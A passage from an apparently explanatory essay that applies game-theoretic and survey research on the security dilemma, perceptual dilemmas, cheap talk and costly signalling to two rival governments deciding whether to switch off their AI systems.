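The second drop, from 0.58 to 0.46, assumes that B made a fresh decision. If 60 percent of trustworthy rivals are too frightened ever to stop first, A learns nothing new from seeing B continue a second time, and its trust should stay at 0.58. The same is true if B hasn't reconsidered, so a rival's AI running for a hundred days does not provide a hundred pieces of evidence about what the rival wants.

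Trust falls much faster if A underestimates B's fear, even though B behaves the same way. Suppose A wrongly assumes that a trustworthy rival would continue only 10 percent of the time. A then expects 7 of the 70 trustworthy rivals to continue, along with the 30 untrustworthy ones, so seeing B continue once cuts A's trust to 7/37, or 0.19. That is too low for a joint shutdown with any of the payoffs in the table.

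Jervis described this mistake as two linked failures of empathy. Leaders do not see that their own weapons alarm others, so they do not see that others may be arming out of fear. In 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested to US Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and said that anyone who claimed the treaty was aimed at them should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By this reasoning, any state that objected to the treaty out of fear revealed its own aggressive plans.

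Too much empathy can also mislead. If A assumed that a trustworthy rival would continue 95 percent of the time, seeing B continue would lower A's trust only from 0.70 to 0.69, and A would hardly ever learn that a rival was dangerous. Jervis gave the example of Britain in the 1930s, where many leaders believed that needless suspicion had helped cause the First World War and so were inclined to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. A minister therefore needs a realistic estimate of how often a frightened but trustworthy government would do what the rival has just done.

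### When one mistake lasts for years

Misreading a rival's actions can be as damaging as misreading its motives. To study this, Acemoglu and Wolitzky let one side choose first and the other respond to what it sees.

Going first can make stopping easier. If A knows that B will copy whatever it sees, continuing can only result in R, so A can no longer hope to lead alone. Stopping results in M if B is trustworthy and E if it isn't. A's trust threshold is therefore (R − E)/(M − E), which no longer depends on L. With the payoffs in the table, the thresholds fall from 0.83 to 0.50, from 0.56 to 0.50, and from 0.50 to 0.17. A 5 percent chance that B will fail to notice A's shutdown raises the first threshold from 0.50 to 0.53.

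This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Koh, whose firms were sometimes tempted to wait for each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky fix the order of moves, so the players can't wait for each other. Two ministers who wanted the benefit of going first would still have to settle which of them would do so.

The two economists then repeat the game, with the sides taking turns to choose first. An observer can mistake a stop for continuing, but never the reverse. The outcome depends on whether a side learns that its rival has misread it.

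In this example, the payoffs are those in the first row of the table, each side starts with a trust of 0.70 in the other, and each stop has a 5 percent chance of being misread. Both ministers are in fact trustworthy. A goes first and switches off, but B's analysts wrongly report that A's system is still running. B would get this report only 5 percent of the time if A were trustworthy, so B's trust falls from 0.70 to 0.10 and B continues. B continues again when its turn to go first comes.

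A sees B continuing but doesn't know that B's analysts made a mistake. B may have innocently misread A's stop, or A may now be misreading B's. If B were trustworthy, the chance of at least one of these errors would be only about 10 percent. A's trust in B falls to 0.19, so A continues. B expected this, and neither minister ever stops again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap.

If B's misreading had been public, A would have understood that B was continuing out of fear. A would have kept stopping on its own turns until B read one of those stops correctly. In this version of the model, two trustworthy sides always reach a joint stop eventually. Misreadings can therefore trap them only when combined with misunderstanding, in this case A's ignorance of what B thinks it has seen. So rivals should tell each other what their monitoring shows, even when it is unwelcome.

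Governments often disagree about who changed course first. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said his country's policy on Taiwan had not changed but China's apparently had. The Chinese defence minister told the same conference that Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders, not the mainland, were changing the status quo.

Forgetting can help end a standoff. In a third version of the game, each side remembers only what it saw in the previous round, as might happen if every minister served briefly and left poor notes. A new minister sees that the rival's AI is running but doesn't know how the standoff began. After many rounds, one side has probably misread the other even if both are trustworthy, so the standoff is only weak evidence that the rival is untrustworthy. Eventually a minister tries stopping again, which restores peace until another misreading restarts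 the conflict and the cycle repeats.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar pattern in Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought repeated civil wars from 1851 on. Hard-line leaders, rather than moderates, arranged the power-sharing agreement of 1957.

Better monitoring reduces conflict only slightly in this version. With the numbers used above, the sides have a 5 percent chance of misreading a stop and make a fresh start every 13 rounds. If that chance falls to 1 percent, they make a fresh start only every 58 rounds, because ministers who rarely misread anything take an apparent betrayal more seriously. The share of rounds in which at least one side is hostile falls only from about 29 percent to about 25 percent. For conflict to disappear, the sides' initial mistrust has to shrink as well.

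This contradicts Kydd's optimistic conclusion, in his 2005 book, that spirals between states that only want security should make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that his conclusion holds when the sides play once, but not necessarily when they play repeatedly with short memories.

Their model also makes the pessimistic assumption that each side cares only about the current round, so nobody ever stops just to find out how the rival will respond. A real minister who expected to deal with the same rival for years might well think one risky shutdown worth trying. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that leaders who look further ahead might escape a trap, as might leaders whose gestures are hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, long associated with apartheid, at the 1995 World Cup.

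### Can both sides be certain and still fail?

In most of these models, two trustworthy sides can stop together if each trusts the other enough. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, argue that even certainty that the other side is trustworthy may not be enough. Most earlier models, including Kydd's, assume that states are unsure of each other's preferences. Acharya and Ramsay instead assume that states are unsure about something that affects both, such as whether military technology favours attack. They think this assumption fits the lead-up to the First World War better than the lead-up to the Second, when the problem was Germany's aims.

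The ministers' shared uncertainty could be about how much a side would gain by running its AI alone. Suppose a true score measures this. The ministers are in an assurance game if the score is above zero and a prisoner's dilemma otherwise. Nobody sees the true score, but each minister gets a private estimate that may be up to one point too high or too low.

A minister whose estimate is 5 knows that the true score is at least 4, so this is certainly an assurance game. The rival's estimate must be at least 3, so the rival is certain of this too. But a rival with an estimate of 3 could not rule out that the minister's estimate was as low as 1. A minister with an estimate of 1 could not rule out that the rival's was −1, and a rival with an estimate of −1 would be sure the game was a prisoner's dilemma and would continue. If the minister's estimate were higher, the chain would be longer but would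 still end with a rival who would continue.

Under Acharya and Ramsay's assumptions, even such a remote doubt prevents any joint stop. Suppose there is a lowest estimate at which a minister would switch off. A minister with exactly that estimate thinks the rival's is equally likely to be lower or higher. A rival with a lower estimate will continue, so the chance that the rival stops is at most one half. If the trust threshold is above one half, this minister does better to continue. So there can't be a lowest estimate at which anyone stops, which means nobody stops, however high their estimate. The result is the same in several versions of the model where the two sides can talk beforehand and the talk itself doesn't affect their payoffs.

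Acharya and Ramsay see this as support for offensive realists, who think fear can keep even peaceful states from cooperating. But they offer the endless chain of beliefs only as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them, and they don't say how often their assumptions fit the real world. Few ministers would follow the chain beyond a couple of steps. And if both ministers watched the same test of the same AI and saw each other watching, neither would have to guess at the other's estimate.

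The result also depends on the trust threshold. In one of Acharya and Ramsay's examples the threshold is one third, and the two sides can stop together if both estimates are above about 2.2 on the scale used here. A joint stop would also be possible with Katzke and Futerman's original payoffs, which have a threshold of 11 percent, but not in the RAND example with a threshold of 80 percent. A minister with the payoffs in the second row of the table has a threshold of 0.56, which is slightly too high for a joint stop. Better defences that raised E from −10 to −7 would lower it to 0.47.

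## Have rivals been shown to misread each other in this way?

Game theory can explain how two trustworthy rivals might keep going by mistake, but only evidence about real rivals can show whether this happens. The best-known study concerns the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Game theorists had usually treated it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower would most like to stay armed while the other disarmed. The psychologist Scott Plous checked this against what people on each side said they wanted. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he surveyed the US Senate and a group of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed American and Soviet political declarations.

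Both sides ranked mutual disarmament first, and both thought that the other's first choice was to be the only one armed. In the letters used for the two ministers, each side put M first and believed that its rival put L first. Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. It involves three different games, two of which exist only in somebody's head:

| | American first choice | Soviet first choice |
|---|---|---|
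| As the Americans see it | M | L |
| As the Soviets see it | L | M |
| In fact | M | M |

In each of the first two rows, one player is untrustworthy, so R is the only stable outcome. In the third row, M is also stable. Each side chooses sensibly for the game it thinks it is playing, but both are wrong about which game they are in.

Plous concluded only that a perceptual dilemma "may" be the best description of the arms race. Plous (1987) followed the survey with an experiment on whether unconditional cooperation at the start could get players out of such a dilemma. Plous (1993) returned to the choice between the two models in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

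### Two explanations for the same answers

An ordinary prisoner's dilemma would also produce the pattern that Plous found if people made their own preferences sound better than they were. Suppose both superpowers wanted to be the only one armed. Few politicians would admit this on a questionnaire, so both groups would claim to prefer mutual disarmament. Both would also report, correctly, that the other side wanted an advantage. Their answers would be the same as in a perceptual dilemma, but the only false ones would be about their own preferences.

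A third possibility is that one side is sincere and the other isn't. The sincere side would then be right to keep its weapons. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a survey if they take everyone's account of themselves at face value.

Plous's review of declarations helps a little, because it shows whether the survey answers matched the two governments' public statements. But governments have at least as much reason to make themselves look good in speeches as senators do in surveys. Private records would be better evidence, since officials have less reason to pretend when they argue among themselves.

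The superpowers each built tens of thousands of warheads, but this is weak evidence that they didn't want to disarm, because two trustworthy sides that distrusted each other would have built them too. Better evidence would be the choice a side makes when it is confident that its rival has stopped, but the superpowers never faced that choice.

Researchers in Australia surveyed federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups about how the United States and the Soviet Union saw each other. Answers differed between groups, but respondents more often described a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma. Many thought both superpowers were aggressive and that a nuclear war was not unlikely.

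This is only weak evidence against Plous, because Australians could see only what the superpowers said and did, which would look much the same in either game.

### Whose preferences count?

The Soviet half of the result has a further weakness, because the respondents were stand-ins rather than Soviet leaders. Any who gave their own preferences had no say over missiles, and any who answered as they thought a Soviet leader would were guessing at another person's preferences, which people do badly if Plous is right.

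The American half includes real politicians, but there are only 100 senators, and those willing to answer questions about disarmament may not be typical. Senators also don't decide alone. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated a debate, the more likely a conflictual decision became, even after allowing for the president's own views. A government whose members mostly prefer M could therefore act as if it preferred L, depending on who took part in the decision.

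Group discussion doesn't reliably correct individual mistakes either. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to biases such as reactive devaluation, which is thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

Political elites can misjudge even the public in their own country. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer and four colleagues, compares surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mainly because they stereotyped it rather than projecting their own views onto it. This matters for the perceptual dilemma because a side that projected its own wish for a joint stop onto its rival would, if anything, overestimate the rival's trustworthiness.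 The study makes Plous's result more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it covers Americans judging other Americans rather than a foreign rival.

### Do people see that their own side looks threatening?

More recent experiments have looked at one likely cause of the mistake, the failure to see one's own side as others do. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to compare how each public saw the other. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents.

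Asking people to imagine the situation from the other side, an obvious remedy, changed which policies respondents preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. The exercise can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals, according to the summary on the *Faculty members* page of the University of Hong Kong, where Quek works. Presumably, someone who already believes that the rival wants to dominate will imagine that motive more vividly.

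Other results are more encouraging. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyses survey data from the two countries on the South China Sea, finds that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation. But little of the reduction comes from people changing their minds about the security dilemma, and nationalism consistently predicts hawkish views. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* links empathy across borders to more support for international agreements, but finds that party loyalty weakens the effect. These findings can all be true if perspective-taking makes some people more conciliatory and others less so, because the average effect would then depend on who takes part.

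Explaining the security dilemma to people doesn't seem to help much. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that might calm their fears: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the security dilemma works in both directions. None of the four easily reduced the sense of threat. Jervis thought the difference between offensive and defensive weapons was one of two decisive variables, but a short survey prompt is a much weaker treatment than years of watching a rival build fortifications instead of tanks.

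People may also try to understand others' fears but fail. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) tested this in a survey experiment with 839 participants in the United States. Half rated why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, using nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half answered the same questions as they thought worried people would. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from people who were at least moderately worried. She also compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers.

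Participants who shared the worry did better than chance. Those who didn't were accurate less often than chance, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. They had apparently tried, but had the wrong idea of a worried person. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first made no significant difference.

Both ministers are afraid of AI, so each should have some idea why the other is. But minister A presumably doesn't regard A's own government as dangerous, and B does. A may therefore understand B's fear of B's AI quite well while badly underestimating B's fear of A. In the earlier example, an underestimate of this sort cut A's trust from 0.70 to 0.19. The ministers' task is also harder than the one in the experiment, where participants knew that the people they were imagining were worried.

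Time pressure may make matters worse. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer report four studies suggesting that people lean towards standing firm when they rely on intuition and towards diplomacy when they think carefully. Ministers who must decide within a week have little time to overcome their first reaction.

Most of these experiments used ordinary citizens, who don't control weapons or AI systems, but this is less of a problem than it sounds. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. A bigger problem is that the experiments measure how threatening people find a rival, not whether they would rather stop together than lead alone. The experiments therefore support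 Plous's account of how the mistake could arise, but can't show that both sides wanted to disarm.

### Asking the people who run AI

Roussel and colleagues' 15 percent figure is based on surveys in which AI researchers estimated how likely a catastrophe was. Those estimates don't show how anyone ranks the four outcomes. An engineer who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster might want everyone to stop, or only competitors. To find out whether AI developers and officials are in a perceptual dilemma, researchers would have to ask each side about M, L, R and E, and what it thinks the other side would answer.

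The questions would have to specify whether stopping means pausing development or switching off a running system, how quickly either side could restart, and how each side would know that the other had stopped.

Ratings would be more useful than rankings because a researcher could calculate a trust threshold from them. Someone who rates M at 8, L at 5, R at 3 and E at −1 has a threshold of 4/7, or 57 percent. Plous found that each side thought the other ranked L first, but this doesn't show how confident they were. A senator who thought this 60 percent likely and one who thought it 95 percent likely would both name L as the probable Soviet first choice. With a threshold of 11 percent, as in Katzke and Futerman's original payoffs, the first senator might still trust the Soviets enough to stop, but the second would not.

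To measure the mistake, researchers could ask Chinese officials whether they would switch off their AI if they were certain that the United States had done so, and ask American officials to guess what share said yes. A guess of 30 percent would be too suspicious if 80 percent had said yes, but justified if 30 percent had. Researchers would also have to ask the same questions with the countries reversed, and ask about second-order beliefs, for example by asking American officials what share of Americans the Chinese officials think would say yes.

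It is possible in principle to survey both sides. The Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey*, from the period of the American "rebalance to Asia", covered elites and the public in both countries. Most respondents were not hawkish or adversarial towards the other country. But the American and Chinese elites wanted different distributions of global power, and better understanding might only make that disagreement clearer.

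Getting honest answers would be harder. One method is to give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would keep our system running even if theirs were off". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 percent of the second group accepted the sensitive statement, but the averages don't reveal which respondents did. But the method needs many respondents. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, two groups of 50 officials would give a margin of error of about 39 percentage points either way. Two groups of 1,000 AI company employees would reduce that to about 9 points, but most of those employees would have no say in a shutdown.

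Researchers could also measure perceived threat indirectly. For *Putting Threat into Perspective*, participants summarised speeches that Bill Clinton and Saddam Hussein had made during a crisis in 1996, and the researchers used the desire for power that participants perceived in the speakers as the measure. Officials could summarise speeches about AI by their own leaders and their rival's. This would show how threatening each side seemed to them, but not which outcome they preferred.

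Even a well-designed survey would be hard to trust if the respondents knew that the rival would read the results. An untrustworthy government would want its officials to look trustworthy, and could tell them how to answer. Their answers would be cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody, so the rival would have little reason to believe them.

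## What makes a signal of restraint believable?

Cheap talk works well enough when nobody gains by lying. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that must choose between a demanding job and an easy one for Sally without knowing her ability. If she would find the easy job boring when able and the demanding one too stressful when less able, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe what she says about her ability. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the company will learn nothing by asking her. A minister who promises to switch off an AI is in much the same position, because they may gain from making the promise whether or not they intend to keep it, so a rival can learn little from the promise alone.

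### Aumann's objection

A promise to cooperate can carry no information, as the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). He used a stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0. Applied to switching off AI, a side gets 9 if both switch off (M), 8 if it continues alone (L), 7 if both continue (R) and 0 if it switches off alone (E). Suppose minister A promises minister B to switch off. If A means it, A wants B to believe it, because M is better than E. If A plans to continue, A still wants B to believe it, because L is better than R. A would make the promise in either case, so B learns nothing from it. B also has good reason to be careful, because the trust threshold with these payoffs is 7/8. Switching off is B's better choice only if B thinks A is more than about 88 percent likely to do the same.

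Both ministers in this example are trustworthy, and each knows that the other would rather they stop together, but the promise still carries no information.

The objection depends on L being better than R. Acharya and Ramsay give an example with M at 12, R at 8, L at 7 and E at 0, in which a side that meant to continue would prefer its rival to continue too. That side would have no reason to promise falsely, and an announcement by one side can make cooperation possible. Acharya and Ramsay admit that such preferences are hard to make sense of between states that fear each other. The preferences would be just as odd here, since a government that keeps its own AI running is unlikely to mind if its rival switches its AI off.

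Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. They call A's promise self-committing, because A would want to keep it if B believed it. But it isn't self-signalling, because A would want B to believe it even if it were false.

Who is right may depend on when A decides. Farrell had argued earlier, in a passage quoted in Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses a move first and a message afterwards, but that matters are "rather unclear" if the message comes first. A minister who has promised to stop, thinks the rival believed it and hasn't yet given any orders will now want to stop. Schlag and Vida (2013) reach a similar conclusion with a model in which players believe messages whenever they can. Talk about intentions leads to the good outcome in Aumann's game, while talk about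 past commitments is useless. (Charness's experiments with students point the same way.)

A cabinet's promise to switch off its AI at a later date may be worth more if the cabinet has yet to decide than if it has already sent out its orders. A statement that the AI is already off is worth very little until somebody checks it.

None of this helps against an untrustworthy rival, which would want to break its promise even if B believed it. B therefore still has to judge whether its rival is trustworthy.

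### How talk can prevent a race anyway

Baliga and Sjöström showed that talk can help even when neither side knows the other's preferences. If governments that would arm no matter what are rare enough, a single round of cheap talk beforehand can cut the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

A version with numbers shows how. Suppose governments differ only in c, the harm each expects from keeping its own AI running. (In the original model, c is the cost of new weapons.) It varies evenly between 0 and 100, and no government knows its rival's. Leading alone brings a gain of 1, and being exposed does 200 of damage:

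- M = 0
- L = 1 − c
- R = −c
- E = −200

Only the 1 percent of governments with c below 1 are untrustworthy. The others have a trust threshold of (200 − c)/199, which ranges from about 50 percent for the most frightened to nearly 100 percent for the least frightened.

If governments can't talk to each other, fear of the untrustworthy 1 percent spreads as it did among the four kinds of government in the earlier example, until every government continues rather than switching off its AI.

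Now suppose both governments announce at the same moment, before choosing, that they are doves or hawks. The obvious code would have frightened governments call themselves doves and the rest call themselves hawks. But an untrustworthy government gains nothing by putting its rival on guard, so it would call itself a dove as well. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is still certain under this code. They found a stranger one that works:

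| Harm expected from own AI (c) | Share of governments | Announces | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.2 | 7% | Dove | Continues |
| 7.2 to 18.5 | 11% | Hawk | Stops only if the rival also said hawk |
| Above 18.5 | 81% | Dove | Stops only if the rival also said dove |

No government would do better by changing its announcement. An untrustworthy government wants its rival to stop, and the rival stops 81 percent of the time if the government says dove and 11 percent of the time if it says hawk. A government with c at 60 expects to lose about 21 by saying dove and 53 by saying hawk, because both systems end up running so often when a government says hawk.

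A government with c at 10 cares most about matching its rival. If it says dove and stops, rivals that falsely say dove will sometimes leave it exposed, and it loses 15.5 on average. If it says dove and continues, it loses 9.2. If it says hawk, it always knows what its rival will do and loses only 8.9. Two governments that say hawk can safely stop together, since each has shown that it isn't an untrustworthy government posing as a dove.

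The hawks' honesty also helps the doves, because once the hawks have identified themselves, 92 percent of the remaining governments will stop when they meet another dove. Even the most cautious government in the bottom row of the table needs only 91 percent, so the fear stops spreading.

Two governments picked at random now both stop 68 percent of the time, instead of never. If one government in a thousand were untrustworthy, they would both stop 88 percent of the time. But with these payoffs, the code stops working once more than about 3.7 percent of governments are untrustworthy.

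Some doves also get hurt, because in about 12 percent of meetings one self-described dove stops and the other doesn't. Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of cheap talk can prevent a race without sometimes letting untrustworthy governments exploit peaceful ones. Their example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one and later abandoned the limit.

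The model doesn't justify expecting real governments to sort themselves like this, because it also has an outcome in which everybody ignores the announcements and continues, and another in which the announcements work only about half the time. Still, the result shows that Aumann's objection doesn't prove that talk is always useless. Governments with the same reason to want a rival to stop can still differ in how much they want to know what the rival will do, and that difference can make talk useful.

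Whether cheap talk can reassure also depends on the source of the fear. Baliga and Sjöström say it can't be the solution when the problem is an unreliable warning system. Acharya and Ramsay found that cheap talk often fails when both sides are unsure of the same fact, such as how much an AI running alone could achieve. In the cases they solved, announcements by one side never help if the trust threshold is above one half, and letting both sides choose between two messages doesn't help if the threshold is above seven eighths.

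Making exposure less damaging may be more effective than talk. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) analyze the case where some governments would refrain whatever their rivals did. If E were −80 instead of −200 in the example, the fifth of governments with c above 80 would switch off even if they expected to be alone. This would limit fear, and fewer than 5 percent of governments would continue, even without communication.

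### "We stop if they stop"

A cautious minister would probably make only a conditional promise, such as "We will switch off if they do." This accurately describes what a trustworthy government wants. But two governments can both make this pledge sincerely and still keep their systems running forever, because each is waiting for the other. To switch off, they also have to agree on a date or on who goes first.

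Aumann's objection also applies to the pledge. Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The firm would like the competitor to cut output whether or not it plans to cut its own. But antitrust law restricts talk about prices between competitors, presumably because such talk sometimes works, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense support the law.

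In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, a conditional pledge is a dovish announcement, and it is informative only if some governments decline to make it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is trustworthy. If 95 percent of trustworthy governments and 80 percent of untrustworthy ones would make the pledge, a pledge raises that estimate to 54 percent, while a refusal lowers it to 20 percent. A government that asks for a pledge should therefore expect to learn more from a refusal than from an acceptance.

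A pledge is more useful when the problem is a second-order belief, that is, a belief about what the other side believes. If government A already believes that government B wants a joint shutdown but fears that B distrusts A, publicly exchanging pledges that set a date gives them a plan that each knows the other has heard. Pledges help much less when a government seriously doubts what its rival wants.

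Farrell and Rabin mention that such invitations would become self-signalling if breaking an agreement left a firm sufficiently worse off than never making one. Only a firm that meant to comply would then propose an agreement.

### Signals that an untrustworthy side wouldn't copy

A costly signal is an act that is informative because an untrustworthy side would lose too much by copying it. According to Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, trustworthy sides can reassure each other this way if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy sides will.

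A high cost isn't enough to make a signal believable. Suppose R is 0 and M is 10 for everyone, while L is 8 for a trustworthy side and 14 for an untrustworthy one. Each is considering a signal that would persuade its rival to switch off. The simplest signal is a flat cost, such as publicly burning money.

The trustworthy side would go from R to M, so it would give up as much as 10. The untrustworthy side would go from R to L, so it would give up as much as 14. An untrustworthy side would therefore match any sacrifice a trustworthy side would make. Requiring a sacrifice between 10 and 14 makes matters worse, because only untrustworthy governments would still make it.

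A partial shutdown can be more believable because a trustworthy side loses less from it than an untrustworthy one. A trustworthy side, which fears its own AI, loses some services but also gets rid of some danger, so its net loss might be 4. An untrustworthy side, which wants the lead, gives up part of what it wants most, so its loss might be 16. The trustworthy side gains 10 − 4 = 6 by sending the signal, while the untrustworthy side would end up 2 worse off. Only the trustworthy side sends it, so the rival is right to believe it.

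To draw this conclusion, the rival needs to know roughly how much each kind of government would lose from the shutdown. If an untrustworthy government had a spare system hidden elsewhere, its real loss might be 6 instead of 16, and it would gain 8 by copying the signal.

### How big should the first step be?

A partial shutdown is also risky because the rival may not respond. In Kydd's model, two sides play twice, first for small stakes and then for large ones. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents the model with simple payoffs. For a trustworthy side, M is 2, L is 1, R is 0 and E is −1. For an untrustworthy side, L is 2 and M is 1.

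The trust threshold is 50 percent, so two trustworthy sides that each see only a 20 percent chance that the other is trustworthy won't stop for the full stakes. But they might take a smaller first step and learn from what the other does. The table shows what each side can expect over both rounds, assuming that a trustworthy rival takes the first step and then trusts any side that also took it.

| Size of first step, compared with the second | Trustworthy side: take it / refuse | Untrustworthy side: take it / refuse |
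|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 / 0.16 | −0.08 / 0.32 |

A step of 0.3 is too small to be fully convincing, because an untrustworthy side would take it to exploit its rival in the second round. A step of 0.8 is so big that even a trustworthy side would refuse to take it. At 0.5, the trustworthy side takes the step, but the untrustworthy side would rather cheat at once. Two trustworthy sides can then recognise each other and stop completely.

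Offensive realists call this a Goldilocks problem and doubt that the right conditions ever arise. Kydd replied that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, that step has to be between 0.40 and 0.67 of the full stakes when trust is 20 percent, between 0.20 and 0.25 when trust is 10 percent, and between 0.10 and 0.11 when trust is 5 percent.

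So Kydd is right that the gap never closes, but it gets very narrow. A government that trusts its rival very little would have to judge the stakes, and how much the rival trusts it, with a precision that no intelligence service could provide. (Yoder and Haynes's own laboratory test found that low initial trust does get in the way.)

When trust is high and the first step is small, every government takes it, so nobody learns which governments are trustworthy. The trustworthy ones then stop in the second round because they already trusted the others, and the untrustworthy ones exploit them.

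The model also assumes that the two sides can divide the stakes as finely as they like, which may be reasonable for troops or missiles. An AI that guards a country's networks may be harder to divide, because switching off half of it could remove most of the protection but leave most of the danger.

### One signal after another

An imperfect signal can still be believable if a side can repeat it. Suppose trustworthy governments make a gesture 90 percent of the time and untrustworthy ones make it 30 percent of the time. A rival that starts with a 0.50 probability that a government is trustworthy should raise it to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.30), or 0.75, after seeing the gesture once. A second gesture raises it to 0.90 and a third to 0.96.

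This could be enough for a joint stop. In the earlier example, where M was 10, L 8, R 0 and E −10, the trust threshold was 0.83. It would take two gestures to raise the rival's trust above that threshold, provided that a trustworthy government could then be relied on to stop.

A missing gesture lowers trust more than a gesture raises it. If the rival expects a gesture at the start and doesn't see one, its trust falls from 0.50 to 0.13. After two gestures, one omission lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.56. A government that begins a series of signals therefore needs to be fairly sure it can continue, since an interruption caused by a budget dispute or a change of contractor could look like bad faith.

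The calculation also assumes that the gestures are independent, meaning that an untrustworthy government that has made the first is no more likely than other untrustworthy governments to make the second. Suppose instead that 30 percent of untrustworthy governments have a spare AI and can switch off the main one every month, while the other 70 percent never can, and that the same 90 percent of trustworthy governments make the gesture every time. The first gesture raises trust to 0.75, and later ones leave it there, because every untrustworthy government that could make the first can make the rest.

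A government would be more believable if it sent signals that are hard to fake for different reasons. For example, switching off a military system and letting foreign inspectors question its engineers would together be more convincing than switching off the same system twice. A government that was bluffing and had a spare AI might find the shutdown easy but still fear what the engineers would say.

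### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, which they pay for whatever they do later. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that voters will punish them if they break it.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two differ both in when the costs come and in whether they depend on what the side does later, which leaves two other combinations. Installment costs come later and are due whatever happens. Reducible costs come at the start, but the side can recover some of them by doing what it said it would.

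For instance, building a nuclear base in an ally's country is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. Quek puts the maintenance at about $260 million a year for a NATO base. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because they save lives and property if the state carries out its threat to fight, which offsets some of what it spent. Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. If a government switches off part of its AI, the services it has already lost are a sunk cost, and those it will lose while the system stays off are closer to an installment cost.

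These examples are about threats. For a promise to keep an AI off, a reducible cost might be a large deposit that the government forfeits if it restarts the AI. The table shows how a cost of 5 would affect the untrustworthy side from the earlier example, which valued M at 10 and L at 14.

| Kind of cost | When the side pays | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover it? | M becomes | L becomes |
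|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | 5 | 9 |
| Installment | Later | No | 5 | 9 |
| Reducible (full refund) | Now | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 10 | 9 |

Sunk and installment costs still leave L ahead of M by 4. They can only reveal what a government wants, and only if they hurt an untrustworthy government more, as the partial shutdown did. Tied hands and a refundable deposit change the government's incentives. Once the penalty is above 4, even a government that wanted the lead does better to keep its promise, so its rival no longer needs to know its true preferences.

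The penalty shouldn't apply to a government that restarts its system because its rival has cheated, or few governments would accept it. But a government that wanted to escape its commitment could then claim to have seen signs that the rival's system was running, so someone both sides accept would have to judge the claim.

Quek points out that a government may stop incurring installment costs before the installments are complete, and might need to tie its hands to make the rest believable. A promise to leave half of an AI off for five years reassures a rival only to the extent that the rival expects the government to keep the promise for all five years.

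### Growing power and changing leaders

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the four kinds of cost to AI. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". An adversary that feared this might attack before the AI was ready. The ministers would be promising to keep a system off rather than to use it with restraint, but the two main difficulties Patell and Guest identify affect both promises.

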